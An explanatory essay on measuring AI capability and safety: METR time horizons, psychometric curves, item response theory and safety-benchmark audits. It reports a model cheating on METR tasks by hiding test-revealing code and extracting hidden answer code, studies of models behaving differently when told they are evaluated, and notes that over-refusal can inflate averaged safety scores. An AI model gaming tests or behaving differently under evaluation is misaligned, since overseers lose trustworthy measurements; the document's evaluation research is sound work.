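In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the original study with this model. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Even the lower figure is far above GPT-4's 13% in a similar condition. But the gap between probable and improbable answers was wider for o1-preview, at 45 points (about 2.6 in log-odds), than for GPT-4, at 38 points (about 1.9).

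GPT-4 and the other older models had done much better on common versions of tasks, such as forming acronyms from first letters, than on rare ones, such as using second letters. At first, o1 scored almost the same on both, but its scores were close to 100%. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tasks were too easy to show a difference, so they made two of them harder. When all the words in a list began with i, o1 sorted them into alphabetical order substantially better than into reverse order. With less probable messages, it also did better on rot-13, the common cipher, than on a shift of 12.

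The number of tokens, or small chunks of text, in o1's reasoning provides a second measure, one that isn't capped at 100%. OpenAI hides the reasoning itself but reports the token count. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, yet it used far more tokens on the rare one. The same was true of shift ciphers. On the other three tasks, token use hardly differed, so the evidence that task frequency has an effect is real but inconsistent across tasks.

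The o1 test is two years old and doesn't show whether the pattern holds in the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. Those models would probably score close to 100% on the original tasks, so equal accuracies on probable and improbable answers would be weak evidence that the pattern had disappeared. A fair test would need harder items, a count of the tokens the models generate, or both.

### Where regression fails

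Regression can separate the effects of features only if the features vary separately. When two features have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each effect is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were unrelated, and at 0.99 it is about seven times. Neither effect may then be statistically significant, even though the two features together plainly matter. Collecting more data of the same kind is a slow remedy, because offsetting a sevenfold standard error takes about fifty times as many items. Building items that break the correlation is usually less work, and the ciphers are a good example. Over all 25 shifts, the size of the shift has zero correlation with the number of steps in the shorter direction. The probability of the answer is harder to isolate, because the least probable strings are also not words.

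The effect of a feature that was not coded can be mistaken for the effect of one that was. Rot-13 is the most common shift, but it is also the only one that is its own inverse. Moving 13 letters forward gives the same result as moving 13 back, so a system that goes in the wrong direction still gets the right answer. None of the five predictors in the cipher regression captures this, so part of the spike at 13 could come from this symmetry instead of from memorisation. The other tasks make it unlikely that symmetry explains the whole spike. For instance, GPT-4 did better on the common variant of Pig Latin, which has no such symmetry. Random item effects do not solve the problem, because they account only for differences between items that are unrelated to the coded features. Coding every feature one can think of creates another problem, since some will seem to matter by chance.

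The cipher regression also has no term for the individual word, although every word appears at all 25 shifts. Some words may be easier at every shift than their probability would suggest. If so, Clark's argument implies that the estimated effect of probability is likely to be less precise than the analysis indicates.

Testing too few systems causes a similar problem. To generalise from the systems tested to language models at large, a regression has to estimate how much systems differ. With three randomly sampled systems, the 95% interval for that spread runs from about half the observed value to more than six times it; with twenty, it runs from about three quarters to one and a half times. In practice, the systems are seldom a random sample. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models in the first cipher study, came from one company, and models that share training data or methods may also share weaknesses.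 Testing the same few systems on thousands of items does not solve these problems. With two or three systems, it is sounder to give each one a fixed effect and limit the claim to those systems.

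## How success falls as tasks get harder

Anyone deciding which work to give an AI system needs to know how its success changes with task difficulty. A regression can give difficulty a single coefficient, like any other feature. Researchers who study perception plot the whole curve of success against difficulty, because its shape affects what a system is good for.

### The psychometric function

An audiologist plays tones of varying loudness and records how often a listener hears each one. Plotted against loudness, the success rate usually forms an S-shaped curve that psychologists call the psychometric function. In AI tests the horizontal axis is normally difficulty, so the curve falls instead of rising. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives the usual form:

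$$\psi(x) = \gamma + (1-\gamma-\lambda)\,F(x)$$

F is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 with its own midpoint and slope. The guess rate γ is the success rate of someone who has no idea of the answer, which is 0.5 for a choice between two options and close to 0 for writing a program. The lapse rate λ is the share of all attempts that fail for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

If there is no guessing or lapsing, the midpoint is the difficulty at which a system succeeds half the time. The slope shows how well difficulty predicts success. A system with a steep slope solves nearly everything below its midpoint and nearly nothing above it, while one with a shallow slope fails some fairly easy tasks and solves some very hard ones. The lapse rate limits how reliable a system can be, so a system with a 10% lapse rate will never succeed more than 90% of the time, even on the easiest tasks.

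In this invented example of three systems, task length measures difficulty. A and B both have a midpoint of four hours, but B's slope is two and a half times as steep. C has the same slope as B and a midpoint of about six hours, but lapses on 10% of tasks.

| Task length | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 83% | 98% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 69% | 88% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 57% |
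| 16 hours | 31% | 12% | 17% |
| 64 hours | 17% | 2% | 3% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All three score 50% on a test with equal numbers of tasks at each length. B is the best choice for short jobs that have to go right, and A is the most likely to finish a very long one. C is the best at four-hour tasks, but it still fails 10% of one-minute tasks.

A failure on an easy task is not always a lapse. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts errors as lapses only if they remain where the curve has levelled off, because low sensitivity or too narrow a range of stimuli can also cause errors on the easiest trials. System A fails 17% of the 15-minute tasks even though its lapse rate is zero. An evaluator would need much shorter tasks to tell A's failures from C's, because only A's failures would become rare on them.

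### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses a curve of this kind for its best-known measurement, the 50% time horizon. This is the time humans typically take to do the tasks that an AI model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measurement and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

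The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. The AI model then attempts each task several times. Its working time does not affect the result, so a two-hour horizon does not mean the model can work alone for two hours. It usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

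In a research note from March, METR (2026) sets out the curve it fits to these results. With task time in doublings, it is

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{success}) = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, in log-odds per doubling of task time. The curve has no guess rate and no lapse rate. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 50%. A chance of 80% has log-odds of ln 4, or about 1.39, so the task has to be shorter than h by 1.39/β doublings:

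$$h_{80} = \frac{h}{2^{\,1.39/\beta}}$$

METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The ratio is about 11, or 3.4 doublings, which implies a slope of about 0.4. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays METR's figures for GPT-5, released three months earlier, as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. That ratio is 5.5, which implies a slope of about 0.57. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled but the 80% horizon grew by only two minutes, so a company that needs four successes in five would see hardly any advance.

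Model rankings can also change with the threshold. According to the same post, xAI's Grok 4 had a longer 50% horizon than OpenAI's o3 (1 hour 50 minutes against 1 hour 32 minutes), but o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the record 80% horizon of 20 minutes.

The fitted gaps between the 50% and 80% horizons are wider than a constant failure rate would predict. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. Its success rate would then halve each time the task length increased by its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon would always be about a third of its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon was less than a fifth of the 50% horizon for GPT-5, and less than a tenth for Opus 4.5. One possible reason is that agents are much more likely to fail at some tasks than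 at others of the same length.

### What a shallow slope can mean

Part of a shallow slope comes from using human time as the measure of difficulty, rather than from unreliability in the system. METR reports that on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It found that 83% of the sets of runs by one system on one task were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if repeated runs had been independent. Near the horizon, then, success depends heavily on which task the system gets, and trying again will often produce the same result.

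Suppose that tasks of the same human length vary in difficulty for an AI system, with a standard deviation of two doublings. A system whose slope is 1.0 against real difficulty then has a slope of only about 0.65 against human time. This widens the gap between its 50% and 80% horizons from a factor of 2.6 to about 4.4. The wider gap applies to a user who knows only how long a task would take a person, but a user who can recognise the kinds of task that suit the system could predict its success much better.

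The human times are also noisy. In its March note, METR estimates that 80% of individual timings lie within about a factor of three of the true value. METR relies on experts' estimates for tasks without a usable timing, which Nguyen and Fithian put at 29% of the suite, and 80% of those estimates lie within a factor of four. This noise tends to make the 80% horizon too short. It can also make the 50% horizon too long for the strongest models, because the longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates.

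Slopes should also be compared cautiously because 228 tasks are too few to measure each model's slope well. When METR tested how well different curves predicted a model's results on families of tasks left out of the fitting, a version with one slope for all models did best. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the advantage on all but one of twelve measures. The contrast between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may therefore be largely noise, although the models' true slopes could still differ. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so it adds no information. Sharing a slope also changes the headline figure, lowering the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, from 12 hours to a little over 8. A mistake in METR's fitting method, corrected in March 2026, had also made every curve slightly too shallow, and the Opus 4.5 figures above predate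 the correction.

METR argues that horizons at higher levels of reliability probably follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon, because the 80% horizon does. The 80% trend is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve and are not fully independent, as METR (2026) points out in a January note on the method's limitations. Better results on tasks that a model solves only 20% of the time can flatten the curve and so lower the model's 80% horizon.

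The straight line in log-odds may be wrong. *How to game the METR plot* cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but received a horizon of 59 minutes. It solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, and the fitted curve was too low for the shorter ones. The 60% is uncertain, though, because there were only 14 tasks in the disputed range.

Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve shared by all the systems, which predicted held-out results better. They found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, while difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart. Their result concerns how much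 ability each step of growth in the horizon represents, and they do not dispute that this growth has been exponential.

### Measuring beyond the longest tasks

A curve is easiest to fit when the test has plenty of tasks on both sides of the midpoint. METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours and, by The Decoder's count, only five of at least 16 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little to set an upper limit on its ability. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

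In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a new model from OpenAI, and got three very different estimates of its 50% horizon, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In some submissions it hid code that would reveal the tests used to mark its work, and on another task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work at the upper end. Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours, nine times the length of the longest task in the suite.

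The model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations. The estimates differ so much because a few results on long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%, and discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of those tasks. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors in software and research tasks.

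In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Longer tasks would ease the statistical problem, but a horizon would still apply only to the kind of work in the test. In its January note, METR says that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. The setting seems to matter even within AI research. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's own 80% horizon for real internal research work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The two sets of results are compatible,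 because real projects are messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic marking.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the critic Gary Marcus objected to the alarm over Mythos on different grounds. He argued that the suite still had plenty of room to measure progress at 80% or 95% success, and that a chart with a 50% threshold does not measure reliability at all. He is right that 50% is too low for most uses, but very high thresholds are difficult to use, because measuring a horizon at 99% takes far more tasks than METR has.

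### Failures on easy tasks

Users could manage an unreliable system if they knew of a range of easy tasks on which it never failed. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for such a range in several families of language models and found none (*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, *Nature*, 2024). Items that people found easy were generally easier for the models too, and larger models trained to follow instructions scored better on average. But these models still got some easy items wrong, and they were less likely than earlier models to avoid questions beyond their ability.

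Human checking does not make up for the models' unreliability, according to Schellaert, because people rely on the models too much and miss wrong answers at different levels of difficulty. AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* reports his conclusion that developers of general-purpose AI need to change their approach fundamentally, particularly for high-risk uses.

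The models in the paper are now several generations old. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar problems in o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, but called them anecdotal. Because these examples were selected, they can show that such failures still happened in late 2024, but not how often.

METR has more systematic evidence on later models. In a March 2026 note, it reports that language models still occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and shows that these failures strongly affect the fitted logistic curve. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. If it predicts 99.9% and the model fails, the fit incurs a penalty of 6.9 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.001), compared with 2.3 if it had predicted 90%. The fitting procedure avoids these large penalties by making the whole curve shallower.

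To measure the effect, METR counted every Claude Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline score, fell from 12 hours to 9. The added successes made the curve steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length, and there were too few long tasks to prevent this.

METR tried adding a lapse rate of 0.5% to the curve by multiplying every predicted chance of success by 0.995. It based this figure on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks about once in every 100 to 200 attempts. The new curve predicted unseen results about as well as the old one, so it remains unclear whether these models have a lapse rate in the strict sense. Some tasks that are quick for people may be hard for AI systems.

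Showing that a safe range exists takes many easy tasks. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row, so a perfect score on 300 tasks only just rules out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. METR's January note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. The tasks and their marking would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

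### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple controlled difficulty more tightly by using puzzles whose size they could vary. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, and the researchers varied the number of disks. They compared reasoning models, which they call "thinking" models, with ordinary counterparts, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3.

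On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the thinking models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized ones, the thinking models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero. The paper concludes that thinking delays the collapse, but that thinking models ultimately face the same fundamental limitations as ordinary ones.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) disputes that conclusion. It argues that automatic marking mistook a limit on the length of the answer for an inability to reason, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard it is to find. One of its authors credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.

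The Tower of Hanoi illustrates the objection about length. The shortest solution for N disks takes $2^N - 1$ moves, which is 1,023 moves for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15, although the same simple rule solves both. Suppose a model knows the rule but makes one slip per thousand moves, and that any slip ruins the answer:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
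| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

This model's accuracy collapses as the number of disks increases, even though its skill at choosing the next move stays the same. A person writing out thousands of moves by hand would probably show a similar decline.

Output limits can explain only part of such a curve. At roughly ten tokens per move, 15 disks need about 330,000 tokens, so a model that can write only 64,000 is bound to fail, regardless of its reasoning ability. Ten disks need only about 10,000 tokens, so if the same model fails there, something else must be the cause. It might have made an isolated error, lost track of the position or stopped before finishing.

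The objection about unsolvable puzzles concerns the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of characters have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so a score of zero on those versions is not evidence about reasoning.

These objections don't undermine the results for small and medium-sized puzzles, since none of them explains why thinking models gain an advantage only as the puzzles grow. The zeros on the largest Hanoi puzzles accurately record what the models wrote, but they could reflect either poor reasoning or the length of the answers. The zeros on unsolvable puzzles should be discarded. A fall to zero accuracy is not enough to show a fundamental limitation, because any solver that sometimes slips will reach zero if the puzzles get long enough. The claim would be more convincing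 if accuracy fell well below what the model's rate of slips on small puzzles predicts, and if the model also failed when it could answer with a short program that generates the moves.

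## Estimating abilities and item difficulties together

METR could plot success against task length because people had timed the tasks, and the Apple researchers could count the disks in a puzzle. Most benchmarks have no such ready-made measure of difficulty. Item response theory (IRT), the family of statistical models behind exams such as the GRE, estimates each item's difficulty and each system's ability together, from the response matrix alone. An item counts as hard if even strong systems fail it, and a system counts as strong if it solves hard items. Because each estimate depends on the other, a computer searches for the combination of abilities and difficulties that makes the observed ones and zeros most probable.

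### The Rasch model and the total score

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960. It gives each system i an ability $\theta_i$ and each item j a difficulty $b_j$:

$$P(x_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

The log-odds of success are θ − b, the system's ability minus the item's difficulty. A system with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of success on an item with a difficulty of 1, a 73% chance if the difficulty is 0, and a 27% chance if it is 2. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty changes none of these chances, so the zero point is a convention. Analysts usually set it at the average ability.

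If two systems attempt the same item, its difficulty cancels out of the comparison, so the gap between their log-odds of success should be the same on every item. Suppose system A solves an easy item in 90% of attempts and system B solves it in 73%, a gap of 1.2. If A solves a harder item half the time, B should solve it about 23% of the time. If B instead solves it 60% of the time, B is better than A on the harder item and worse on the easy one, so the two systems can't be ranked on a single ability scale. Researchers can rarely run this check on people, because people remember the question. *Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, points out that researchers can run it on language models by asking the same question many times and counting the successes.

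Under the Rasch model, a system's total score carries all the information about its ability. Assuming that the results on different items are independent once ability is fixed, the probability of a whole row of the response matrix is

$$P(x_i\mid\theta_i) = \frac{\exp\!\left(\theta_i S_i - \sum_j x_{ij} b_j\right)}{\prod_j \left(1+e^{\theta_i-b_j}\right)}, \qquad S_i=\sum_j x_{ij}$$

In the likelihood, a system's ability $\theta_i$ is combined with its answers only in the product $\theta_i S_i$, where $S_i$ is the number of correct answers. Suppose three items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and two systems each solve two of them, one failing only the hardest item and the other only the easiest. Failing only the hardest is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as failing only the easiest, whatever the system's ability. Knowing which item a system failed therefore doesn't help estimate its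 ability, and both systems get the same estimate.

The AIMS Lab chapter also proves the converse: if success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, the Rasch model is the only one in which the total score fully summarizes ability. An evaluator who treats accuracy as a full summary of one ability is therefore assuming that the Rasch model fits.

One check is to look for pairs of items with negative correlations, which should not occur if success on both depends on a single ability. The chapter describes a project that used this and related signs to flag suspicious items in nine benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU. In the best case, human experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious items were faulty. Some had wrong answer keys, and in others the marking program rejected correct answers because of their format, such as "$7.00" when the key had "7".

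### When the pattern of answers matters

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, for each item:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Discrimination is the steepness of the curve. It resembles the slope in METR's formula, except that it is a property of the item and the horizontal axis is ability. If a system has an ability of 1 and an item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, the exponent is −2 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 0.135), or 88%. The table compares this item with one of the same difficulty but lower discrimination.

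| Ability | Chance if a = 0.5 | Chance if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 98% |

When items differ in discrimination, the quantity that carries the information about ability is no longer the number of correct answers but the sum of the discriminations of the items solved. Suppose a test has two sharp items (a = 2) and two blunt ones (a = 0.5), all with a difficulty of 0:

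| | Sharp 1 | Sharp 2 | Blunt 1 | Blunt 2 | Accuracy | Weighted score | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 4 | 0.86 |
| System B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | −0.86 |

*Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability in AI evaluation, warns that such differences are easy to misread unless evaluators state which theory they are using. A higher estimate for A is right if the items with high discrimination measure the construct better than the others do. But high discrimination only means that an item agrees with the rest of the test. If most of the test rewards memorised answers, the items that depend most on memory will have the highest discrimination, and the weighted score will measure memory even more faithfully than accuracy did.

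*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted these models to the responses of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, with 5,255 items in all. An answer counted as "correct" if the benchmark rewarded it, which usually meant refusing a harmful request. Within every benchmark, the items' discriminations varied roughly tenfold, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model on all eight. The Rasch model still did better on seven under a stricter criterion that penalises each extra parameter. The researchers chose the two-parameter model to identify the most informative items.

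In the two-parameter model, a unit of ability has no fixed meaning across items, because a gap of one unit changes the log-odds of passing by 2 on a sharp item and by 0.5 on a blunt one. Discriminations are also hard to estimate from few systems. If every strong system passes an item and every weak one fails it, the item's estimated discrimination grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their language models into two halves and picked the 25 sharpest items in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on the benchmark AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Priors that pulled extreme values towards the middle raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

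Discrimination also determines how much an evaluator learns from asking a question. The information an item gives about ability is

$$I(\theta) = a^2\,P(\theta)\,\bigl(1-P(\theta)\bigr)$$

When a system has an even chance of success on an item, the item gives an information of 1 if its discrimination is 2 but only 0.0625 if its discrimination is 0.5, a sixteenfold difference. After each answer, an adaptive test updates its estimate of the system's ability and uses this formula to choose the next question. With about ten questions selected in this way, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the full scores on three of the eight benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than with ten random questions. The advantage shrank on longer tests, and by 50 questions random selection did as well or better on five of the eight. Spagliardi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item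 Response Theory*, also found that adaptive testing works on very varied safety benchmarks.

Even when the pattern of answers adds nothing to the estimate of ability, it can help detect a system that may not be answering in its usual way, such as one that fails easy items and passes hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by telling language models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, sometimes on every question and sometimes only on certain ones. They then flagged improbable patterns, using a threshold that would also flag 10% of ordinary models. This caught 90% of the runs with extra caution in one category of harm and 97% of those with extra caution after a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because a uniformly cautious model produces the same pattern as an ordinary model with a higher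 score. The models in this test were told to be cautious, and one that had learned to deceive its evaluators might be harder to catch.

### Several abilities at once

A single ability can't describe a system that is strong in mathematics and weak in law next to one with the opposite profile. Multidimensional IRT gives each system several abilities and each item a separate discrimination, or loading, for each of them. With two abilities, the formula is

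$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_1\theta_1+a_2\theta_2+d)}}$$

where d is higher for easier items. Suppose an item has a loading of 1.5 on reasoning and 0.5 on knowledge of the law, with d = 0. A system with abilities of 2 and −1 has log-odds of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and a 92% chance of success. A system with the reverse profile has log-odds of −0.5 and a 38% chance. The two abilities are compensatory, because enough of one makes up for a lack of the other.

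Which end of a dimension counts as high is arbitrary. If an analyst reverses the sign of every system's second ability and of every item's second loading, the product $a_2\theta_2$ stays the same and so does every prediction. A strong negative correlation with a dimension is therefore as informative as a strong positive one, and signs matter only for showing whether items or benchmarks agree or disagree with each other. The direction of the axes is also arbitrary, like that of a grid on a map, which can be redrawn without changing the towns' positions relative to each other. Analysts have to choose a convention for placing the axes and then work out from the items what each axis might stand for.

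### BenchMIRT's audit of sixteen benchmarks

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) applies this method to find out what benchmarks measure. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, fitted the model to the results of 100 language models with publicly available weights on 16 benchmarks, with more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten belong to Ai2's own safety suite. The fitting procedure received no information about which were which. It produced two dominant dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety, and they reappeared whenever the team repeated the analysis from scratch. These are some of the correlations between the language models' benchmark scores and their positions on the two dimensions:

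| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic questions | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| BBH | Reasoning tasks | 0.94 | −0.20 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | Resisting attempts to get round safety training | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
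| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

HarmBench and WildJailbreak both have negative correlations with the safety dimension, and both are close to the maximum strength. The correlations are negative only because the dimension happens to run from safe to unsafe in this solution, so the minus signs do not mean that safer models did worse on these benchmarks.

BBQ is the most surprising entry because evaluators commonly group it with safety benchmarks, but its scores closely follow general reasoning and are almost unrelated to the safety dimension. Ai2 gives the example of a question about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, which tests for age bias but also requires keeping track of who is who and relying on the evidence provided. A low score may therefore partly reflect poor reasoning. The correlation could also arise if developers of the most capable models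 had trained them harder against stereotypes, in which case BBQ would be measuring bias. Testing models on matched questions that require the same reasoning but involve no stereotype would help separate these explanations.

WMDP tests knowledge of subjects whose misuse could be dangerous, such as biology and computer security, and a model scores higher when it refuses or doesn't know the answer. Models with stronger general reasoning tend to score lower, so a developer could raise a model's score by making it less capable. The correlation between WMDP scores and the safety dimension is not statistically significant.

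Some benchmarks also mix questions that depend on different abilities. Of WildJailbreak's 2,250 prompts, 250 are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too readily, which the next section treats as a response bias. Success on the harmful prompts correlates mainly with safety, while success on the harmless ones correlates more with general reasoning. Because only a ninth of the prompts are harmless, the overall score looks like a nearly pure measure of safety.

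HarmBench has a similar split. Its direct requests, such as one for a phishing email, and its contextual requests, which supply background material for the model to act on, both align with safety. Requests to reproduce copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, align with it much less. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, reached much the same conclusion using other data, the published responses of 81 language models to 398 HarmBench items. They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several IRT models to the rest, and compared the probabilities that each IRT model assigned to the hidden responses. The typical probability was 72% for the best IRT model with a single ability and 77% for one with separate abilities for direct, contextual and copyright items. The direct and contextual abilities correlated at 0.79, but the copyright ability correlated with the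 other two at only 0.60 and 0.45.

A plausible reason, according to Stewart and colleagues, is that whether a model can reproduce a song depends mostly on what it memorised in training. A model that never learned the lyrics passes the item without refusing. Even with the copyright items removed, a single ability explained the results less well than separate abilities for direct and contextual requests, though the difference was much smaller. Two language models assigned all the scores, so a quirk in their judging could have produced part of the pattern.

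BenchMIRT also predicted whether a model would answer a held-out question correctly, with 79% accuracy, compared with 70% for a simple method that assumed the model would do about as well on each question as on the whole benchmark. Some of the nine-point gain may come from accounting for the difficulty of individual questions, which the simple method ignores, rather than from the second dimension. For example, if every model solved the same half of a benchmark's questions and failed the rest, the simple method could do no better than chance, while a method that accounted for difficulty could predict every result. Comparing BenchMIRT with a one-dimensional IRT model would be a fairer test of the second dimension.

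The plain benchmark average did slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their likely success on randomly chosen held-out questions. This is unsurprising, because the average over a large random sample of questions directly estimates the average over the others. Ai2 also notes that all the language models date from March 2025 or earlier, and that a different choice of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. The dependence on benchmark choice limits how much the main finding proves, since six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks would be expected to produce a reasoning dimension and a safety dimension. The results for BBQ, WMDP and the copyright items are more informative, because they went against the labels.

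Ai2 found that a well-chosen tenth of the questions produced nearly the same ranking of models on each dimension as the full set. It warns that a developer could use the same information to remove the most revealing safety questions and create a test that an unsafe model would pass.

### How many kinds of safety there are

BenchMIRT found one dimension of safety, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found at least two and perhaps three across their eight safety benchmarks. They first estimated a separate ability for each language model on each benchmark, using the 134 models with complete scores. Then they used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying dimensions that would reproduce the correlations among those eight abilities. One dimension explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

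They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The benchmarks divided as follows:

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the answers were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity measure; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

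The clearest result is that benchmarks within the first factor oppose each other. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and ability on it had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Averaging all three partly cancels out these differences and favors models that refuse indiscriminately, because refusing raises a model's scores on two of the benchmarks and lowers its score on only one. When the researchers reversed OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging all eight benchmarks, the correlation between the model ranking from a random sample of 25 items and the full ranking was 0.82 instead of 0.65. Reversing the scores makes the average more coherent but not a better measure of safety, since a model would then gain points for refusing harmless requests.

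The number of factors is less certain. Two of the usual criteria supported three factors, but another version of one of them supported two, as did one criterion in a separate analysis of the individual items. The researchers treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. That is compatible with BenchMIRT, whose data included six reasoning benchmarks and a different selection of safety tests. A distinction that stands out among eight safety benchmarks may be minor in a collection where models differ most in reasoning.

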